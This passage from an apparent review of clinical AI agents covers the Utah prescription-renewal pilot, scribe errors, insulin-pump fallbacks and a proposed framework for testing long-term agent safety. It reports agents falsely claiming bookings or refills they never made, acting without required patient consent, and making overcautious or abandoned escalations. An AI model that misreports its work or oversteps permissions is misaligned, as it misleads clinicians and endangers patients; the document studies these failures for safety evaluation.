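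The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was that the agent had failed to produce the right commands. Treatment plans were often too short, and questionnaires had gaps. Another 22 comments were about the recording controls and other parts of the workflow, 18 were about the level of detail, and 8 were about statements the agent had attributed to the wrong person. Twenty-six comments contained praise.

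In one visit, the agent attributed a father's psychiatric problems to his daughter, the patient. Its prompt had been vague about recognising speakers, so the developers rewrote it to distinguish between the patient, clinician and family. They also switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. Complaints of this kind then fell to two, but because the developers made both changes, it is unclear which helped more.

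Fixing the short plans required changes to the software. The developers rebuilt how the agent detects instructions in a conversation, changed the format of its commands and let clinicians add their own preferences. After a release in November 2025, complaints about thin plans almost stopped.

Other problems came from the interface. A clinician who had paused a recording could not stop it without resuming it first. The developers added permanent play, pause and stop buttons and a display of the current status. Their tests on stored cases could not have revealed this fault because they begin with a finished transcript.

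Shah and colleagues also list a problem more worrying than any of these, in which one patient's data contaminated another's with no clear cause. They give it as an example of an issue that needed longer investigation, but do not report how often it happened or whether it affected anyone's care.

Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their monitoring and repair process works. It may well have helped, but these are percentages of comments, not visits, and they could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Clinicians who gave up on the agent would also have stopped reporting errors.

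The developers also tested seven versions on 823 stored cases. The first four, which differed mainly in prompts and data formats, had median scores between 83.3% and 84.0%. The fifth used newer language models and scored 94.7%. Shah and colleagues accept that better models probably raised these scores more than their changes to prompts and formats did.

Of the stored cases, 736 came from real visits and 87 were synthetic. Clinicians who did not know which was which recognised the synthetic ones in 86.4% of their assessments. Speakers in the synthetic transcripts always waited their turn, whereas real conversations contained interruptions and sudden changes of subject. A test that relies on synthetic conversations may therefore leave out disruptions that an agent has to handle.

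### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's system goes further, because the company intends it to renew prescriptions without a physician in later phases of the programme. Physicians have been involved so far, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the programme as working without them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for Doctronic's prescription renewal system. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine. The system compares the photograph with pharmacy dispensing records from Surescripts, a prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in health and any blood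 tests that were due. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose.

Physician review becomes lighter in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal after it goes out. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's reported 250 prescriptions per drug class, which would mean far more review, but the agreement counts patients. A physician still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

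A case goes to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, if the system detects conflicting information, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication. Cases that are too complex also go to a physician, though the agreement does not set out the thresholds. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

#### If the patient has changed since the last prescription

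The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, depression and asthma. The version in the signed agreement also includes spironolactone, which the woman with high potassium takes. Reviewers had some drugs removed before the launch, so spironolactone may no longer be eligible.

If a patient asking for a renewal mentions vomiting or a high potassium result, the system should refer her to a physician. But she may not know about the result, or may not think a stomach upset matters. Surescripts can't supply the missing result because it only records what pharmacies dispensed. If her cardiologist told her by phone to stop the drug, the prescription may still look active.

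The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged this weakness in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which lists what a full health record could add, including kidney function, blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital letters. The office concedes that such information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's system is for.

The Office nevertheless advised against requiring access to the record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse. It argued mainly that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve long queues of requests with little individual review, and most American states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. Requiring access would also exclude patients without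 a regular doctor (about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate), and going without medicine can be dangerous too.

That comparison has some merit, but an emergency refill is meant to cover a short gap. A system that renews for 90 days at a time could continue an outdated treatment for much longer. The Office also argues that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of spironolactone, or with the Office's own proposal that patients on chlorthalidone, another drug that affects body salts, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

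The memorandum proposes further limits for riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each refill, and any "yes" would go to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit after about 90 days, so the agent would no longer depend on the patient's account alone.

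#### What the first results measure

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

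If the system had been working alone, the disputed renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. As a share of all requests, they come to

0.72 × 0.09 ≈ 0.065

or about 65 in every 1,000. Not all of these would have been mistakes. Human Progress quotes a summary in which at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. If two physicians reviewed every case and the 91% counts their individual reviews, both wanted more information in 3% of cases and they disagreed with each other in about 12%. Most of the disputed renewals would then be ones on which physicians themselves differ.

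A bigger problem is that the physicians judged each case from the information the system had collected. If the system didn't ask about vomiting, or the patient didn't mention it, the history would still look complete and the physician would probably agree. A high rate of agreement therefore shows that the system and physicians usually drew the same conclusion from the same answers, but not how often those answers left out a change in the patient.

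Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers also worked for Doctronic and that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. If the first phase kept to its limit of 250 patients and none were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

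After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. The company's analysis rated the disagreements between the system and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet and planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

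In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence that they are safe and a way to report harm.

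In October 2026 Utah expanded the experiment, announcing a second refill system, from August AI, and systems for acne treatment and pelvic floor therapy. August AI's system also checks for gaps in treatment and for suicide risk, and prescribers will at first review its refills before patients receive them, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also signed agreements with two large health systems and plans to use outside evaluators. These newer pilots have no published results.

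### Advice that has to reach the clinician in time

AI Consult advises clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi but cannot order tests or prescribe drugs itself. It is included here because its developers measured whether busy staff respond to the software, which most agent studies do not measure.

The tool reads the record while the clinician fills it in, and checks the work at fixed points such as the choice of diagnosis or treatment. A green signal means it found no concern, yellow means it has advice the clinician can choose to read, and red means the clinician must read the advice before continuing. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for help, which added a step to an already busy visit.

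*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

At first, clinicians with the tool ended 35–40% of visits with a red warning unresolved. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, showed clinicians how they were using it and recognised those who used it well, and the share fell to about 20%. The reduction in errors therefore came from the tool and the campaign together, and another clinic might see less benefit from the software alone.

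A red warning interrupts clinicians, but it appears just after they make the decision it concerns, so it is probably easier to act on than a message about a patient seen hours earlier. Timing also matters when an agent asks a doctor to approve its actions. In the potassium case, a correct question about pausing spironolactone doesn't help if it sits unread in an inbox.

The group with the tool had fewer errors in the record, but its patients did not clearly feel better. When Penda contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and PATH, a global health organisation, set up a randomised trial to examine patients' outcomes more directly.

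### Insulin pumps that lose their sensor signal

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, and too much or too little insulin can kill them. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, a program calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. The person usually still has to tell the system about meals, but between meals and overnight it acts without anyone's approval.

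These devices have been tested in the kind of randomized trial that language-model agents lack. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) followed 168 people. The share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the group using Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing set that carries insulin into the body failed. The controller's decisions could not help because the insulin was not reaching the body.

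Sensors regularly lose contact with the pump, for instance when someone lies on the sensor or leaves the pump in another room. After 20 minutes without a reading, Control-IQ stops adjusting the insulin and returns to a rate that the user and clinician set in advance. Omnipod 5, a competing system, gives the lower of the preset rate and its own recent estimate. Both resume automatic control when readings return.

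Neither device relies on the last reading for long. They detect missing data because the next reading is due at a known time, and they switch to a treatment that someone has already judged acceptable. The fallback's preset insulin rate may still be too high for someone whose glucose is already falling, so the devices also alert the user.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of such controllers to plan for these gaps. Under the rules it introduced when it authorised Control-IQ in 2019, a device must keep treatment safe when communication fails and when it resumes. The maker must test what happens if an important event, such as a pump blockage, occurs during the gap, and the device must store a record of critical events for later investigation. In 2023 guidance on devices that adjust treatment from a patient's own measurements, the FDA recommends defining a fallback mode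 and considering whether users who rely on automation will be ready to take over.

Utah's renewal system has no comparable federal review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

#### Where the comparison breaks down

An insulin controller follows one main measurement and adjusts one drug, while a clinical agent may have to combine laboratory values, letters, phone calls and a patient's vague remark about feeling sick. If the patient doesn't mention her salt substitute, no timer can detect the omission, because nobody was expecting the information at a particular time.

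The fallback is also harder to define for an agent. A pump can return to its preset rate, but an agent that stops work may leave a patient without her heart medicine or a blood result unread. For many tasks the only safe fallback is a person, who must be available and know what remains unfinished.

Developers can also test an insulin controller on a simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials. The FDA has not accepted any simulator of a whole ward in this way. A controller applies the same calculation each time, whereas a language-model agent can respond differently to identical information, and its supplier may replace the underlying model.

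The comparison still works for some narrow tasks. An agent that manages potassium tests could have a maximum age for each result and a deadline for each repeat sample, with a named clinician to take over if either limit is exceeded. These rules would detect a missing blood sample but not the unreported vomiting.

### Why incident reports miss omissions and delays

An incident report exists only if somebody notices a problem, connects it to the agent and takes the time to report it. This is most likely when the agent does something visibly wrong, such as recording a father's illness as his daughter's. If the agent never books a repeat blood test, there is no wrong entry to find, and the patient may not know the test was due.

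Delay is also hard to detect. The agent might wait a day for a sample, another for a doctor's reply and a third because the clinic is closed. Each wait looks reasonable in the record. If the woman then arrives at another hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm, the staff will treat her potassium without knowing about the agent, so they will have little reason to suspect it.

Hospitals can miss most prescribing errors even when people make them. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook et al., 2015) compared an audit of patient records at two Australian hospitals with the incident reports. Staff had not detected 78.1% of the prescribing errors that were likely to harm patients, and they had reported only 1.3%. An audit like this finds errors in existing orders, but an order that should have been written and wasn't is harder to find, because the auditor has to work out what the patient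 needed.

Utah's arrangements depend heavily on people noticing problems. The agreement obliges Doctronic to report any harmful outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but does not require it to contact every patient afterwards. The patient's own doctor receives no alert about a renewal. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that it is up to the patient to tell the doctor, although the renewal appears in Surescripts for any doctor whose EHR is connected to it. Doctronic may therefore be unaware of the high potassium, and the doctor who knows about it may not know that the prescription was renewed.

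Clinicians' comments on Hyperscribe can also miss problems that appear later, because they were written during or just after a visit. A follow-up missing from the plan might cause trouble months later, when nobody connects the trouble with the recording. The review of 35 real cataract calls also left out missed warnings.

There appears to be no published, confirmed case in which an autonomous clinical agent harmed a patient by mishandling a change in condition, missing information or an interruption. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because few such agents have acted without a clinician's approval, the published samples are small, and voluntary reports are least likely to include these kinds of failure.

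## Long-term failures predicted by safety analysis, and tests for them

Safety analysts can look for dangers before anyone reports an injury by examining how the parts of a task fit together. In November 2026, Liu and Liu did this for clinical agents that work for weeks or months. In their main example, which is invented, an agent for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin makes no obvious mistake but still leaves a dangerous gap. Tests of single tasks would miss this failure. Nobody has tested the safeguards they propose.

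### A postponed blood test with no owner

The patient takes warfarin because of a blood clot in a vein. Too much of the drug causes bleeding and too little allows new clots to form, so a clinic regularly measures how long the blood takes to clot. It reports the result as an international normalized ratio (INR), which for most such patients should be between 2 and 3. This patient's results have been stable.

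The next test is due while the patient is travelling. The agent follows a clinician-approved protocol, postponing the test briefly and continuing the usual dose. It reports that the last INR was in the right range, then closes the task because it has reached the patient and dealt with the request.

Someone checking these steps one by one could approve them all if the protocol allows a postponement for this patient, but together the steps can leave the patient without monitoring. Closing the task may remove the only reminder, and if nobody is responsible for the new test, nobody will notice when it doesn't happen. The patient has heard that the last result was good, so has little reason to ask. If another doctor then prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, the INR can rise to a dangerous level with no test booked to detect it.

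The danger depends on how the clinic works. The same steps may be harmless if the clinic keeps its own recall list, because the list will show the test as overdue.

According to Liu and Liu, the risk grows with how long consequences stay unresolved, how many important actions have followed a clinician's last review of the case, and how much earlier actions influence later decisions. A single action, such as writing a misleading summary in the record, can be enough.

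Few researchers study this kind of risk, in healthcare or elsewhere. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. They put 105 under behaviour, such as whether an agent completes its task, and only 14 under whether its performance holds up over time. They did not assess the quality of the papers.

### Open obligations and recovery margin

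The postponed INR test is an open obligation, a follow-up that nobody has completed. Liu and Liu propose a ledger that lists the required action, the deadline and the responsible person for each open obligation. The entry for the INR test would stay open until the result arrives, someone confirms that it belongs to the right patient, and a clinician reviews it and arranges any further follow-up. An authorised person could also close the entry by cancelling the test and recording why. Passing the entry to a colleague would not close it, and the colleague would have to accept it.

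The ledger would make omissions visible because a separate program can detect when a deadline has passed. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar criterion for follow-up: whether an agent systematically returns to unresolved concerns, plans and decisions.

Recovery margin is the opportunity that remains to correct a patient's care before acceptable options run out. It has three parts:

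| Part | What it covers | Possible signs for a patient on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Whether treatment can still work | Last INR and its trend, symptoms of bleeding or a clot, other changes in health |
| Operational | Whether staff can test, reach and treat the patient in time | Time left before the deadline, time needed to get a result, whether the patient answers, whether a clinician is free |
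| Informational ("epistemic" in the paper) | Whether there is enough reliable information to recognise the problem and choose a response | Age of the INR, completeness of the drug list, source of the dose instructions |

Liu and Liu advise against adding the parts into one score, because a good INR from last month does not make up for being unable to reach the patient now. The margin can also shrink while the agent does nothing, since the last INR gets older every day.

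An action that staff can easily undo may still use up the margin. Reopening a closed task takes seconds, but somebody has to know it needs reopening. Conversely, nobody can take back a dose the patient has swallowed, but staff can still treat its effects if they are observing the patient closely.

The same postponement is riskier for a patient who lives two hours from a laboratory than for one who lives next door. Liu and Liu warn that giving the agent less freedom with remote patients could also harm them, because they may have no clinician available to do the work instead.

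To protect the margin, they want software outside the agent to restrict its permissions while a clinician still has time to act. If the deadline were approaching and nobody had confirmed the new INR test, the agent could still contact the patient and track the test, but could not postpone the test again or change the dose. The patient would keep taking warfarin unless a clinician decided otherwise. The restriction would remain until a clinician had reviewed the case and explicitly restored the agent's authority.

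### Seven failures to look for

Researchers have produced several of the predicted failures in short experiments. Others are inferred from how agents work, or predicted without direct evidence from clinical agents.

| Failure | Example with warfarin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost follow-up | Nobody arranges the postponed test | Observed within single sessions; predicted over months |
| Unsafe persistence | The agent keeps the old test date after learning of the antibiotic | Observed in individual simulated cases; rate unknown |
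| Stale information treated as current | A month-old INR passes for today's | Observed in experiments |
| Late or excessive escalation | The agent calls a clinician too late, or about every harmless change | Observed in experiments |
| Errors copied into the record | "INR stable" passes from one note to the next | Observed for one round of copying; predicted for several |
| Clinicians unable to take over | A nurse cannot tell what the agent has already promised | Only predicted |
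| One defect repeated across patients | The agent treats every booked test as a completed one | Inferred |

The clearest experiment on lost follow-up, *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on 75 administrative tasks in simulated healthcare software, such as requesting an insurer's approval or enrolling a patient in a care programme. The best agent solved 28.0% of them. In a separate test, two agents received 25 cases of one type in a single session rather than individually. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on care management cases and GPT-5.5's on insurance reviews both fell from 32.0% to 2.7%.

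The agents started many cases, saved partial work and moved on. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. A full context doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-5.5 filled its context and had to condense its earlier work several times, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did, and they finished similar numbers of cases. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by starting a separate agent for each patient, but it would then need something else to track the whole queue.

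Unsafe persistence is harder to measure. *Seeing Is Not Acting* tested models at 240 decision points from the hospital records of 40 patients. When the 12 models with usable answers recognised the relevant new evidence, they still failed to make the linked change in their assessment or plan in 74% to 91% of cases. Three physicians answered 50 of the same questions and scored an average of 19 percentage points higher than the models on choosing the next actions.

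Those percentages don't measure how often models unsafely persisted with a plan. The models had to match reference answers, so a different but reasonable action could count as a failure. They also answered each question without seeing their earlier answers, so they had no plan of their own to persist with. In another part of the study, four models worked through whole cases and kept their history, and only 11.5% of their actions moved a case forward. That figure doesn't measure unsafe persistence either, because an action that achieves nothing may waste time without being dangerous.

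Stale information can come from the agent itself. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models intensive care data and asked how likely the patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. With the current data unchanged, raising the earlier estimate given to the model from 10% to 90% raised its new estimate by 26 percentage points. When the main model received its own earlier estimate, its new estimate became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Instructions to put the new evidence first did not solve the problem.

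These models were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the main one was barely better than chance at the task even without an earlier estimate, so larger models may behave differently. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) describes a longer test, with 20 simulated patients and 1,800 days of conversation in total. On 180 occasions, the agent has to use the most recent value, such as the current dose on day 45 after a change on day 12. The developers write the patients' key statements in advance, so the test measures memory but not how treatment changes a patient.

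Escalation means calling in a clinician or sending the patient to more urgent care. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models chose the right action each time a patient revealed something new. Their average scores across the four possible actions (macro-F1) ranged from 31 to 50 out of 100. With a short instruction, the range rose to 47 to 63, but the models still made many errors about when to act. An agent's risk estimate can also stay too high after a patient improves. In the ventilator experiment, strong signs that a patient was getting worse raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26.

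No published experiment appears to have tested whether a clinician can take over a long case from an agent. Liu and Liu base their concern about such handovers partly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. Clinicians face a further difficulty because the agent may have written parts of the record they must rely on.

The prediction that one defect will affect many patients is an inference from how hospitals use software. If thousands of patients have the same agent, its faults can affect all of them. Some faults may also recur consistently, since GPT-5.5 failed some PhysicianBench tasks on every attempt. Comparing the agent with its own past results would not reveal a fault that was there from the start, and incident reports often miss omissions. Liu and Liu recommend comparing the agent's patients with similar patients whom human staff manage at the same time.

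### A completed task with poor triage

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, examined a related problem in short conversations. Ten models each acted as a primary care assistant in 1,200 simulated conversations. The assistant could book appointments, request refills, message a doctor and put the patient in a queue for a video visit. Two language models then graded each conversation on six measures, including task completion and triage quality (whether the assistant asked enough questions and recommended a suitable level of care).

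These are the shares of conversations that six of the models passed:

| Model | Task completion | Triage quality |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 32% |

In a typical failure, a patient taking several drugs asked for a routine refill, and the agent arranged it without asking about symptoms. Agents did better with clear emergencies, which even weak models usually recognised. But the weakest agents sometimes withdrew a correct recommendation for urgent care when the patient objected. Qwen3-Next-80B often reported bookings or refills that it had never made. For a patient on warfarin, a false report of a booking could lead to a required blood test being marked as done when it had not taken place.

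Part of the gap between the triage and task completion scores comes from the grading. The grading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored triage about half a point out of five lower than clinicians did, and task completion slightly higher. These models also ranked first and second overall. The grading does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash completed tasks equally well but differed by 24 points on triage, since both had the same graders.

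Better instructions may close much of the gap. Vatanparvar and colleagues used the results to write instructions about screening and safety, and pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every measure. The instructions and the grading reflected the same ideas about good care, so the gain might be smaller with real patients. The conversations averaged only 6.5 turns, and none included a follow-up the next week to check whether the refill had been safe.

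An agent can also reach the right result while breaking required procedures. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, for example by finding out who will pay for a walker. The cases include long delays, deadlines and unanswered calls. In 28% of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, the agent broke a required procedure, most often by acting without a necessary permission such as the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but followed all the rules in only 52.5%.

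When the researchers gave two models a route known to work, the share of fully correct runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The models could carry out the steps but often failed to find them. A long-term test should therefore not tell the agent which steps to take or when something has changed.

### A simulated month of warfarin monitoring

A test based on the warfarin example could follow a simulated 68-year-old man for 30 days. His last INR, measured four weeks before the test begins, was 2.5, and his next INR is due on day 3. The agent receives the clinic's protocol and its normal tools but is not told what will happen. Clinicians would have to set the exact deadlines.

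| Day | Event | Expected response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | He is travelling and asks to postpone the test | Check that the protocol allows it, book a new test, name a responsible person and keep the obligation open | Whether the record has a date, a place and an owner |
| 8 | He misses the new test, and no message announces it | Notice the missing result and contact him the same day | Time from the deadline to the first contact |
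| 10 | Pharmacy data show a new antibiotic, co-trimoxazole, which strengthens warfarin | Arrange an urgent test and alert the warfarin clinic, without changing the dose | Whether the plan changes, and how quickly |
| 11 | The record system fails for 18 hours | Use a backup list and the phone, then reread the record | Lost obligations and duplicate orders |
| 12 | He doesn't answer the phone | Try another contact and pass the case to a named clinician | Time until the clinician accepts the case |
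| 30 | The month ends | Leave no obligation overdue or without an owner | Number of such obligations |

The simulator would calculate his INR every day from the warfarin dose, the antibiotic and the time since he started it. If the agent delays the test, the result should be worse when it arrives. Some runs should change the order of events so that developers cannot prepare an agent for one fixed sequence.

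Other runs should contain no danger. For example, the new drug might not affect warfarin, and the man might answer the first call. Testers need these runs to count unnecessary alerts. Without them, an agent that called a clinician about everything would get a perfect score.

The rate of unsafe persistence would be

unsafe persistence rate = (times the agent kept its plan) / (times new information should have changed it)

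Clinicians would decide beforehand which events to include in the denominator. The log should record whether the agent opened the pharmacy data, so that failing to open it is not counted as unsafe persistence.

A comparison with usual care needs three groups:

- Nurses from a warfarin clinic manage the simulated patients with their normal recall list.
- An agent manages the same patients with the same recall list.
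- The agent also has the obligation ledger and the automatic limits on its permissions.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether the agent does better or worse than usual care. Comparing the last two would show whether the framework's ideas add anything to a recall list. The nurses would need a realistic number of patients, because looking after one simulated man would be too easy. The simulator could skip the hours in which nothing happens, so the nurses would not have to spend a month on the test.

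Yao and colleagues offer a useful format for writing such cases, in which each episode specifies the starting information, the event that changes the situation, the actions the agent can take, the reference decisions and the grading rules. Their episodes are short, so covering the month would take several in a row, with the consequences of each carried into the next.

### Stopping the agent and handing over to a clinician

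Researchers can use the same month to test takeover, in which a clinician takes responsibility for work that an agent had been doing. They would stop the agent at some random moments and some dangerous ones, such as the afternoon of day 12. By then the last INR is 40 days old, the man has missed a test, he is taking an interacting antibiotic and nobody can reach him. The clinician would have to find this out and decide what to do next.

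Liu and Liu suggest comparing clinicians who receive different information:

- the EHR alone
- the EHR and the agent's unedited history
- the EHR and a structured handover from the agent
- the EHR, the structured handover and further support for tracking the current state of the case

The structured handover would follow I-PASS, a method hospital doctors use to hand patients over to a colleague. It covers how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, and what might go wrong. The receiver then repeats the main points back. An agent would also have to report its own important actions, what it is unsure about, and every open obligation with its deadline.

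Some clinicians should begin with no knowledge of the case, like a doctor starting a night shift might, while others should have checked on it from time to time. The main measures would be how long the clinician takes to accept responsibility, what share of the open obligations they find, and how good their next decision is. Each clinician should see a given case only once, because the second time they would remember details such as the antibiotic. Handovers between two clinicians would provide a fair comparison, since people also forget to pass things on.

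A structured handover could make matters worse if it is wrong. An agent that has lost track of the INR test will leave it off the list, and a tidy list may discourage the clinician from checking the record. Some test handovers should therefore omit the antibiotic on purpose, to measure how often clinicians find it themselves.

### What 300 runs without a failure can prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent simulated months and never loses a follow-up. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean result would be

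0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A failure rate of about 1% is therefore compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. In a health system with 10,000 such cases, that rate would mean about 100 lost follow-ups. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The runs also have to be independent. If researchers ran ten scenarios 30 times each and the agent always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the 300 runs would provide only ten independent observations. The true failure rate across scenarios could then be as high as 26%. Real agents vary somewhat between runs, so the 300 runs would be worth somewhere between ten and 300 independent observations. Adding new patients and new orders of events is usually better than repeating the same month.

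Comparing the agent with nurses takes many cases too. If nurses lost 5% of follow-ups and the agent lost 3%, a study would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simulation with human participants is unlikely to be that large, so it would mainly detect big differences.

### Cost and realism

Reviewing the results would probably cost more than running the agent. A full 141-run evaluation in *BABA-Bench* costs $28 to $770 per model, or at most about $5.50 a run. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $16,000, though simulating a month could take more steps and so cost more. A clinician who spent 15 minutes on each run would need 750 hours to review them all. Code can check deadlines, owners and duplicate orders, leaving clinicians to judge the less clear decisions. Takeover tests would still need clinicians' time.

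Realism is a more serious problem, as it is with any simulated patient. Warfarin is a fairly good drug to start with, because a routine blood test measures its effect and doctors know many of its interactions. The man's behaviour is harder to simulate, since people miss tests for reasons that may not appear in any record.

Vasudevan and colleagues reduced one source of error by keeping all the facts and changes in ordinary software. Language models translate what the agent says into a request and put the software's answer into words, but they cannot add facts. Before using a case, the researchers confirmed that an agent could solve it safely with the tools it had. Both methods would work in the simulated month, but neither shows that the simulated patient is realistic. Liu and Liu accept that simulations can reveal how a failure happens without proving that an agent is safe in a clinic. They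 want later studies to run the agent silently beside normal care, then give it limited authority.

### Extra alerts and existing safeguards

The safeguards could produce too many alerts. Each restriction on the agent asks a clinician to review a case, and a clinician who receives many such requests may start approving them without much thought. A test has to weigh this against missed emergencies. Yao and colleagues propose the score

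*U* = *u*₁ × *TP* + *u*₂ × *TN* − *c*₁ × *FN* − *c*₂ × *FP*

where *TP* and *TN* count correct decisions to call or not call a clinician, *FN* counts missed calls and *FP* counts unnecessary ones. The other letters are weights that researchers choose.

Those weights can determine which agent scores better. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients need a clinician. One agent misses 1 of them and makes 200 unnecessary calls, while another misses 4 and makes 20 unnecessary calls. If correct decisions earn no reward and missing a patient counts as much as 50 unnecessary calls, the first agent's penalty is 250 and the second's is 220, so the second is better. If missing a patient counts as much as 100 unnecessary calls, the penalties are 300 and 420, so the first is better. Yao and colleagues therefore require researchers to declare the weights before the evaluation.

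Even with a well-chosen score, there may be too few clinicians to handle the alerts. In that case, Liu and Liu recommend adding supervision or giving the agent less to do. Turning off important alerts would hide the problem.

Hospitals may also already have what they need. Most parts of the framework come from existing practice, including recall systems, limits on what software may do, handover methods and teams that respond when a patient deteriorates. Liu and Liu say their contribution is to combine these, with the patient's recovery margin determining how much authority the agent keeps. They name two results that would count against it. One is that poor recovery margin predicts late escalation, unsafe persistence or difficult takeovers no better than the severity of the illness and the agent's task scores do. The other is that the combined system prevents no more failures than established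 safeguards, or prevents more only by producing an unacceptable number of alerts.

The ledger seems the most promising part, because a missed deadline is easy to define and check. Recovery margin is more speculative, since nobody yet knows which values should trigger a restriction. Neither would add much to a short task that ends with a clinician's review. They would be more useful for follow-up outside specialised clinics, such as a repeat potassium test in primary care, where there may be no dedicated recall list. A warfarin clinic with a good recall list may already catch most missed tests, provided the agent cannot remove a patient from it by closing a task.
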